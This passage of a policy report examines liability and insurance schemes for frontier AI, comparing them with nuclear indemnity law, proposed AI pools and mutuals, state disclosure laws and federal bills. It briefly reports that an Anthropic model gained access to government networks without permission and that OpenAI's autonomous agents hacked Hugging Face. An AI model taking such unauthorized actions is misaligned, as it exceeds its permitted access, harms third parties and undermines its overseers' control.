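The department is using the same authority for plants that make reactor fuel. If its indemnity applies to them, a fuel plant under a department contract would have up to $16.6 billion of protection. An identical plant with an NRC license would pose the same danger to its neighbors but would probably have no protection under Price-Anderson, because the NRC never extended the scheme to most fuel plants. A company that starts with a department contract and later moves to an NRC license could therefore lose its indemnity.

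### What a federal contract could do for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers already sell to the federal government. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, arranged for those agencies to use ChatGPT and Claude for a nominal $1. The announcements didn't mention indemnity, but the full terms of such agreements are mostly not public, so an indemnity clause is hard to rule out.

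Section 170d would be of little use to these companies because it covers only nuclear accidents. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, is broader and lets the government grant contractors unusual terms for national defense. An agency can use it to indemnify a contractor against risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". An AI risk could in principle qualify, such as the risk that a model meant to defend military networks disables civilian ones.

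The Department of Energy describes Public Law 85-804 as a fallback for work that Price-Anderson doesn't cover, and says its use is never mandatory. The contractor has to request indemnity, and senior officials have to approve it. Under the standard clause, the government pays only what insurance and other sources don't, and a subcontractor gets indemnity only if the contracting officer approves it beforehand.

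| | Large reactor license | Department of Energy contract | Public Law 85-804 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is coverage automatic? | Yes | Yes, if the work carries a nuclear risk | No, the agency decides |
| Who pays first? | The operator's insurer | The government | The contractor's insurer, if it has one |
| Does it protect strangers to the contract? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on total liability for one accident | About $16.3 billion | $16.6 billion | None |

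Even a generous agency could cover only harm connected to its own contract. Suppose a developer sells the same model to a thousand private companies and to the Army, which uses it to plan supply routes and indemnifies the developer. If the model sends a convoy's fuel to the wrong place and a depot explodes, the government might pay the victims. But if a criminal uses a commercial account to shut down a hospital's computers, the Army's contract would not apply, so the developer and the hospital's patients would be no better protected than before.

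A nuclear contractor often does all its dangerous work at a government site, under the contract that creates the risk. A frontier developer usually trains its model with private money and sells it to many customers, including the government. Indemnity limited to government contracts would not cover most uses of the model, or most of the ways it could cause a catastrophe. A developer that sold nothing to the government would have no coverage.

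The *Cotter* decision suggests one exception. If the government paid a company to train a model under a contract with a clause like Mallinckrodt's, lawyers could argue that any later harm from the model arose "in connection with" the original work. The model would be comparable to the leftover uranium, and anyone who ended up with a copy would be in Cotter's position. But people can copy a model without limit, unlike the fixed quantity of uranium residue the government sold, so an agency that borrowed the nuclear wording could be promising to pay for accidents at companies it didn't know existed. The agency would need to specify which copies and uses the indemnity covered, and when the coverage ended.

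Congress could avoid the problem by treating the development and supply of a frontier model as the covered activity, whoever the customer was. Developers would then sign an agreement about liability itself, as reactor operators do, and it would cover commercial use. But reactor operators sign because they can't run a plant otherwise, and the Department of Energy's contractors sign because they want the work. A developer with plenty of private customers might turn down both the government's business and its indemnity, especially if the agreement came with safety rules and penalties.

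## What do proposals for AI liability pools say about licensing?

Most published proposals for an AI liability pool don't ask the government to license developers. Several would have a legislature order developers to buy insurance, pay a fee or cover one another's losses. Developers couldn't refuse such an order, as they can a government contract. But someone would still have to track which companies it covers and act against any that ignore it. Licensing does both for nuclear reactors, while many of the AI proposals leave at least one of these tasks unresolved.

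An exception is AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which suggests making a minimum amount of catastrophe bond coverage a condition of a license. Investors in a catastrophe bond put money in a trust beforehand, earn a high return, and lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. This suits an industry whose companies may be unable to pay the damages they owe, because the money is already set aside. Nobody has yet sold such a bond for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes this to the lack of an accepted trigger for payment, because an event that investors can easily measure, such as an outage at a model provider, may bear little relation to policyholders' losses.

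### Compulsory insurance without a license

Trout's version of the nuclear model applies to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He suggests the law could identify them by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what the event harmed (such as critical infrastructure). He doesn't choose among these tests or say who would apply them. In nuclear law, the Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and an AI scheme would presumably need an official or a court to do the same.

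The words "easily could have" extend liability to near misses. Suppose a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, but the virus spreads poorly and only three people fall ill. The developer would owe them damages without proof of negligence. Insurers would pay little for claims like this and learn a lot about the risk. But someone would have to judge how close the event came to a catastrophe, and the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute that judgment.

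Once an event qualified, only the developer would be liable. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses. Trout would make insurance compulsory and cap the developer's liability. He doesn't set a specific cap, but argues that raising it much above, say, $200 billion would make developers do less AI work without making them more careful. $200 billion is about 12 times what American nuclear law provides for one accident.

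Trout's proposal would cover developers of "frontier foundation models", but he gives no threshold. He proposes neither a license nor a registry, and he names no penalty for a developer that trains a model without insurance. He wrote the paper in 2024 as an independent researcher. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), by January 2026 he was a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents. His more recent proposals could therefore bring business to his employer.

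*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes insurance as an alternative to "predictive licensing regimes", presumably those in which officials judge a model's safety before anyone has used it. Under its three-tier scheme, frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, the industry would run a shared pool, and the federal government would provide reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against the rarest and largest losses.

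Unlike the nuclear pool, Stetler's would cover recurring losses that are less than catastrophic. If it covers only those losses, a developer's competitors would contribute little after the worst accidents, and the government would bear more of the cost.

Stetler also mentions "adaptive eligibility criteria". Such criteria could turn a duty to insure into something close to a license. Suppose the law forbids training a frontier model without insurance, and insurers reject any developer that hasn't tested whether its models help with cyberattacks. A developer that skipped the tests couldn't lawfully train a frontier model, just as if an agency had refused it a license. It might be able to try another insurer, but Trout expects AI insurers to combine into a single group, as nuclear insurers did. If they did, that group's refusal would be final.

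### A fee before each training run

Some AI disasters could be too large for any insurer to cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers against these disasters and charge them a fee for each training run. The government used to charge reactor operators for indemnity at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout wants the AI fee to depend on the risk, so that a developer would pay less if it made its models safer.

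To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, every year or so. They would typically estimate how likely a given disaster is within a given time if someone trains a model with a given amount of computing power. The government would score the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents also predict how everyone else will answer. Respondents are paid more when their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of respondents put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and the group had expected only 15% to say so, those respondents would be paid well. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so they can usually expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

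A developer has a reason to understate the risk because it pays the fee. Trout suggests either raising the reward for good answers or excluding a developer's estimate from the calculation of its own fee. Under the second option, developers could still raise their competitors' fees by reporting high risks, so Trout would make most of the survey's respondents independent experts and fine anyone who colluded. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

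The program would be mandatory for developers whose training runs exceed a threshold of "effective compute", which is the number of operations in the run multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Suppose the threshold were 10^26. If a government agency estimated that algorithms had become three times as efficient, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26, and its developer would have to join. The developer couldn't be sure whether it had to join until the agency published the factor.

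To train a new frontier model, a developer would also need to have taken part in the last survey. If the survey were held every January, a company founded in March would have to wait until the following January. This requirement is a form of permission, but a weaker one than a reactor license because no official judges whether the company is competent. Trout doesn't specify a penalty for training without taking part in the survey or paying the fee.

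Trout recognizes that the indemnity would be worthless after an extinction, because the government couldn't pay either. For that risk, the fee is only a tax on danger. Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, adding more public funds to projects that several developers had chosen to support.

### A federal backstop and licensed verifiers

Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS in September 2026, proposes that Congress prepare a Price-Anderson-style scheme and introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses businesses can't insure. Private companies would then bear a first layer of losses, and the AI industry would fund a second through charges after an accident. Federal money would cover only losses above both layers.

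Allen wants Congress to define a qualifying event in advance by the type of model failure and the size of the combined losses, and to name an official who certifies it. He cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a warning. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and didn't settle until January 2024. Victims of an AI accident could face a similar wait if the law didn't clearly define a qualifying event.

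Allen also cites *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, as sketching an AI scheme with about $500 million of private coverage and a pool in the low tens of billions. This seems to be a misreading. Trout and colleagues give $500 million and about $13 billion as the layers of the nuclear scheme, and they label the proportions in their AI diagram as illustrative. Neither report is good evidence of how large an AI pool should be.

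The two reports also have overlapping backers. AIUC led the July report, whose 37 listed authors include employees of the insurer QBE, the broker Aon and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. Another author works at Fathom, a nonprofit that paid for the CSIS report and developed the idea of licensed verifiers, which the CSIS report recommends.

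These verifiers, or independent verification organizations, would check AI systems against measurable safety standards. Connecticut has authorized its consumer protection department to license up to five of them from July 2027. Using one will be voluntary, and a company that passes will be able to use the result as evidence if someone sues it. The plan therefore licenses verifiers rather than developers. A developer could train a frontier model without hiring a verifier unless another law required it to, as a draft bill in Congress would. Allen doesn't specify which developers would fund the industry's layer of the backstop or what would oblige them to pay.

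Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also co-wrote the July report, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Allen replies that the state could withdraw a bad verifier's license, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules help, but a verifier would still depend for income on the developers it checks. Allen's better answer is that an insurer could use the verification and still have its own money at stake.

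Henson, in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, would apply the Price-Anderson model to AI in fields such as health care and transportation, with its own pricing model and government oversight. The scheme might not need a new license in every field, because some AI medical devices already need federal clearance before sale. But because it would apply to finished products, it could miss a general-purpose model that someone used for a cyberattack.

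### Liability that attaches by statute

A legislature can also make developers liable without setting up an agency. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. Under the bill, a company is a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and controls a frontier model. The 10^26 figure is in brackets, so each state can choose its own.

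The bill defines a frontier model as one that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing catastrophic harm. A court would probably apply this test after an accident, when it would be easy to meet because the model would already have caused a catastrophe. Before an accident, a developer would have more trouble knowing whether the bill applied to its model. The developer wouldn't have to file anything, and no official would tell it whether the model was covered.

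Harm counts as catastrophic if it includes any of the following:

- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. If a medical chatbot's advice killed 100 people in different towns within 12 months, all their families could sue under the bill, but if 99 died, none could unless the harm qualified in another way. The first families to sue might not know whether enough people had died for the bill to apply.

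Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full damages and could seek a share from the others. A developer that published its model would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes from any copy or modified version for five years after release. This five-year limit partly settles when a developer that has stopped training could leave a scheme.

Cloud providers, customers and companies that build products on the model would be exempt from liability under the bill, but victims could still sue them for negligence under existing law. The bill therefore doesn't create legal channeling. It doesn't create economic channeling either, because no insurance or indemnity would cover the damages those parties owe.

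The bill may accidentally forbid insurance. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill. The bill's findings show that the drafters were thinking of developers that push their liability onto business customers, but a liability insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify the developer. A state that wanted to combine this bill with compulsory insurance or a mutual would need to add an exception.

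The bill contains no pool and no cap, so a developer could still be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. If a developer with $20 billion caused $50 billion of harm, and no other developer had contributed to the model, its victims would be $30 billion short. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes making the other frontier developers pay that $30 billion, which it calls shared residual liability. Its author, Friedman, is a law student who had a research fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI.

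Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. If *E* is the unpaid amount and *r* is a developer's risk score, then developer *i* would pay

*E × rᵢ ÷ (the sum of r for all developers except the one that caused the harm)*

If four other developers scored 4, 3, 2 and 1, they would pay $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion of the $30 billion. Under the nuclear rule of equal shares, four companies with one reactor each would pay $7.5 billion apiece. Friedman hopes developers would watch one another more closely if they had to pay for one another's disasters. However, an AI catastrophe could reduce the value of every AI company, leaving the others less able to pay when they owed the most.

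Friedman treats the rules for membership as a separate design question. His model is the state guaranty association, through which insurance companies pay the policyholders of a failed insurer. He looks to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges banks according to risk, for the formula that sets contributions. Both precedents depend on licensing. States require insurers to join a guaranty association as a condition of doing business, and banks need a government charter. A legislature could instead base membership on computing power, but it would still need someone to collect reliable figures from each developer and calculate the shares.

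### An insurer that developers own

Developers could also join a pool by agreement. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published by Lawfare on September 22, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so each developer's money would help pay for the others' accidents. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their safety research. All three authors work at AIUC.

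Trout and colleagues had sketched the same idea in July. The mutual would be a nonprofit covering catastrophic risk, and it would work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers but not rely on them for most of the money. A developer would become a member and buy a policy, whose terms would define a covered event. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

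The nuclear precedent is closer, and its record is impressive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. Trout recounts that the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by sharing warnings they had ignored.

But the institute took those warnings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well as to the utility's board, and the Commission could shut the plant. The Commission also requires reactor operators to insure their own property against accidents, which gives them a reason to join the mutual. The mutual mostly covers that property damage, while American Nuclear Insurers handles claims from the plant's neighbors. The mutual is therefore a good precedent for companies inspecting one another, but a weak one for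 a mutual that pays the public in an industry without a licensing agency.

An AI mutual might also struggle to attract the right members. Careful developers may not want to pay for a reckless competitor's accidents, and reckless developers may not want to be inspected. Developers can cooperate voluntarily. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies planned to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. But agreeing on standards costs much less than promising to pay a competitor's damages.

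### Which proposals could start without a licensing agency

| Proposal | Who is covered | What triggers it | Who pays | What brings a developer in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, compulsory insurance | Developers of frontier models | A "Critical AI Occurrence" | The developer's insurer, up to a cap | A legal duty to insure; no threshold given |
| Trout, government indemnity | Developers above an effective-compute threshold | An AI disaster too large to insure | The government, which charges fees beforehand | Mandatory participation, including in the survey |
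| Stetler | Frontier model developers | Losses of different sizes, by tier | Insurers, an industry pool, then federal reinsurance | A legal duty to insure |
| Henson | AI products in fields such as health care | Harm from an insured product | Government-backed insurance | Not stated in the article's abstract |
| CSIS | Insurers and developers | An event that an official certifies | Private companies, the industry, then the government | Not specified |
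| Future of Life Institute | Developers above 10^26 operations | 100 deaths or another catastrophic harm | The developers of the model | Training and controlling a frontier model |
| Friedman | Frontier AI companies | Damages a developer can't pay, or another set threshold | The other frontier developers | A statute; membership rules are a separate question |
| Trout, Kvist and Dattani | Members of the mutual | An event the policy covers | The mutual, with members' money | Joining |

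The Future of Life Institute's bill would need the least government administration, partly because it doesn't set aside any money for victims. A state could pass it and leave the rest to the courts and its attorney general. The bill would take effect about 90 days after it passed.

The mutual could start without any new law if enough developers wanted it. It would need a state insurance license, but its members wouldn't need a license to build AI. It is probably the quickest way to create a fund for victims. But developers could leave or never join, so the company that causes a catastrophe might not be a member.

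Trout's compulsory insurance, Stetler's three tiers and Friedman's shared liability don't need an agency that approves developers, but they do need an office that can identify developers and check their insurance or calculate their shares. A registry might be enough. Trout's government indemnity would need an agency that does much more, including running the survey, estimating the cost of each disaster and keeping the computing threshold up to date.

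The compulsory schemes also need insurers to offer enough coverage, and licensing developers wouldn't by itself make them offer more. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage in total. Five developers with that much coverage would have $1.5 billion combined, less than 1% of the $200 billion in Trout's discussion of the cap. Trout and colleagues think coverage in the billions is possible by 2030 for businesses that use AI agents, if insurers cooperate.

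A federal backstop could fill that gap, but only Congress can create one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* says this option has the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest political prospects for now, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government and insurers to agree on one. Congress passed Price-Anderson without waiting for a disaster, but reactor companies were holding back until it passed, while AI developers are already building without a backstop.

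## Which registers and approval systems for frontier developers exist or are proposed?

No American law requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. California has required safety documents and incident reports since January 2026. From January 1, 2027, New York will also require the largest developers to file a statement with a state office and pay toward the office's costs, which is the closest thing the country has to a registry. Federal officials test some models before release, but the companies take part voluntarily. Three proposals in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, and one of them would require approval before any advanced model is released.

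### What California makes developers file

California's SB 53 requires companies above its revenue threshold to publish a framework on their websites explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments of the model and discloses how much outside evaluators took part in them.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

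The company doesn't register, apply for anything or pay a fee. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold might never write to the state, because it publishes its report on its own website and only has to contact the office after an incident. So the office should know who the largest developers are, but it has no complete list of the companies the law covers.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2%. People harmed by a model can't sue under SB 53, but they can still bring an ordinary tort claim. The incident reports might help them prove it, but California exempts the reports from its public records law.

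### New York's filing and fee

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislative leaders, and the 2026 amendments replaced the ban with duties much like California's. The amendments also created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

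Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office, identifying the company and its main owners, and keep it current for as long as they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office divides its running costs among the companies that file. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

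This makes New York's system a registry. The office doesn't judge whether the company is competent or its model safe, so it can't reject a developer for being dangerous. The fee pays for the office's staff, not a fund for victims.

New York's choice of the Department of Financial Services may matter more than the disclosure form. The department already licenses and examines insurance companies, while California's emergency managers have no comparable experience. If New York's legislature later wanted large developers to carry insurance, it could add proof of a policy to the disclosure statement, and the department would know how to check whether the insurer could pay.

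The ownership details would also be useful after an accident, because it isn't always obvious which company is the developer. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Accounts of the agreement that AI companies signed at the White House that September list xAI, while the government's December statement about it lists SpaceX. Victims would care whether they could collect from the parent or only from the subsidiary.

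### How federal officials review models now

The federal government once came close to having its own registry. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, which would have given it a current list of frontier developers without requiring it to approve any of them. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the department never finished the rule.

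His administration later returned to testing, this time by agreement. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models, had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements let the government evaluate models before public release and study them afterward.

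Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 1. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to work out whether their models would count as "covered frontier models", prepare for classified tests, and allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing that version after industry objections, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

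In August, officials met the main companies to go over a framework for these reviews. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described the framework as voluntary and found smaller developers unhappy with the secrecy.

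A liability scheme for frontier AI could use the federal "covered frontier model" designation to decide which models need insurance, but only if the government made the criteria or the resulting list public. If the tests are classified and the framework is private, an insurer can't tell which models it would have to cover, and a developer just outside the group can't tell how close it is to being included. Nuclear law, by contrast, lets anyone look up which reactors need insurance and how much.

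### The accord and its December deadlines

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The signatories promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, independent audits, and a board committee at each company to review the results. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

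Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The accord had no dates in it until the task force met the companies on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they agreed:

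| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

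The wording gives the companies a lot of discretion. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 30 because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It could also write its own minimum standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

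A company that missed these deadlines would break a promise but would not violate any law specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, and it might argue that breaking a publicized safety pledge is deceptive, though that theory is untested for this accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the Commission.

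Part of the federal system may have become compulsory. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) says that on October 9 the administration began requiring all AI companies to report and fix security incidents, after an Anthropic model gained access to government networks without permission. It adds that the penalties are unclear. AiSeek is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence for a change of that size. A president also can't normally impose a reporting duty on private companies without a statute. Until the legal basis is clearer, a liability scheme shouldn't depend on that duty.

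The word "voluntary" may understate how much influence officials have. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. A developer that wants government contracts may well feel unable to refuse a review. But informal pressure does little for a liability scheme. If a developer released a model after an unrecorded conversation with an official, a court would have no document showing whether coverage had begun, what it included or what the developer had promised in return.

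### Three proposals that would let Washington block a model

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Three that Hashim and colleagues compared in December come closest to what a liability scheme would need. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first backed in July. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

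The MONITOR Act is a bill that would license models. A developer would need approval before releasing a model, and independent verification organizations, rather than government staff, would do the checking. If the regulator did nothing, the developer would have to wait.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the company and test its model before anyone used it, including its own employees. The model would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep people in meaningful control of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

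The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations and lets the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. A developer would know that someone would evaluate its model, but not exactly what result would be good enough.

The distinction between an approval and a power to block matters for liability because it affects when insurance can start. An approval is a dated decision that names the developer and the product, so insurance can start from that date. If a regulator only has the power to block a model and doesn't use it, there may be no decision. A drafter who wanted to attach coverage to the SAFE AI Act or the revised FRONTIER Act would need to pick another event, such as the start of testing or the filing of a verifier's report.

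According to Hashim and colleagues, only the SAFE AI Act has a liability regime. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This closely fits a 2026 case in which OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a class-action suit followed. The regime fits less well when the user intended the action. If a model shut down a hospital's computers on a criminal's instructions, the hospital might have to rely on ordinary tort law.

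In their summary, Hashim and colleagues mention no compulsory insurance, industry pool or liability cap in any of the three. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would therefore do nothing about developers that can't pay the damages they owe.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would create civil penalties and give the Secretary emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after passage.

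### Bills that would override the states

The Great American AI Act came before these three. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan circulated the draft in June 2026 (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Its best-known provision would instead have preempted, or overridden, state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If the final wording had covered the RAISE Act, it would have suspended New York's registry, the most convenient place to attach a state insurance requirement, for the registry's first three years.

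In July, Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Trahan's revised version doesn't override stronger state laws. She has said she is still talking to Obernolte, but he hasn't formally joined the new bill.

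Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), and override state AI laws. If the final bill let victims sue over a breach of that duty, they would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. Congress avoided this problem for serious nuclear accidents with the 1966 waiver.

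The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Department already indemnifies and fines its nuclear contractors, so it has more experience doing both than the Department of Commerce does. The bill doesn't provide for insurance or indemnity.

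None of these bills is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will expire. Sponsors will then have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control, which may suit Schiff and Trahan. But Trump was still opposing federal AI legislation at the end of September, according to Duball, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also called consensus "elusive". Of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

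### Where the administration and senators stand on liability

The administration has said much more about testing models than about who should pay when one causes harm. The accord's four points concern audits and internal controls. As Duball describes them, they don't require insurance, create a compensation fund or protect the companies that sign from lawsuits. The December commitments don't do any of these things either.

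The White House made its clearest statement on liability in its March 2026 legislative recommendations, when it asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. This would partly shield developers from the states, but a penalty isn't the same as damages in a private lawsuit, and the recommendation leaves the boundary unclear. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, which would rule out the kind of agency that the MONITOR Act requires. In December 2025, Trump had already told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

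In November 2025, after an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might guarantee loans for the company's computing power, Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that if one developer failed, others would take its place. He was discussing a company that runs out of money rather than victims who can't collect, but his reasoning would make federal indemnity harder to defend, since indemnity also puts public money behind a private company's losses. A scheme in which the industry paid first, and the government paid only victims, would be easier to reconcile with his position.

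Bessent's seat on the task force could matter if the administration ever considered insurance for AI. The Treasury Department runs the federal program that shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, and its staff would be an obvious choice to run a similar backstop.

Some senators want developers to face more liability. Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning, and void contract terms that unreasonably limited a developer's liability. By September 2026, the Senate's negotiators had included the duty of care in their draft, and Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

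Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, instead proposed the RISE Act of 2025, which would protect a developer from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, makes a mistake while using its model. To qualify, the developer would have to publish detailed information about the model and keep that information up to date. The bill shows how Congress could tie liability protection to disclosure without requiring a license. However, it does not require developers to carry insurance, so a patient could lose a good claim against the developer without gaining another source of payment.

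Developers face lawsuits under laws that weren't written for frontier AI. Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. The plaintiffs in the Hugging Face suit rely on California's computer-crime law and argue that OpenAI can't escape liability by saying its agents acted autonomously. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars that defense. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to want a settled liability scheme.

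### What a liability scheme could attach to

| System | What the developer must do | Can officials block a model? | Liability or insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety documents and report incidents | No | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | File a disclosure statement, share the office's costs and report incidents | No | None |
| White House accord | Hire an auditor and set internal controls, voluntarily | No legal power | None |
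| MONITOR Act | Get approval before release | Yes | None reported |
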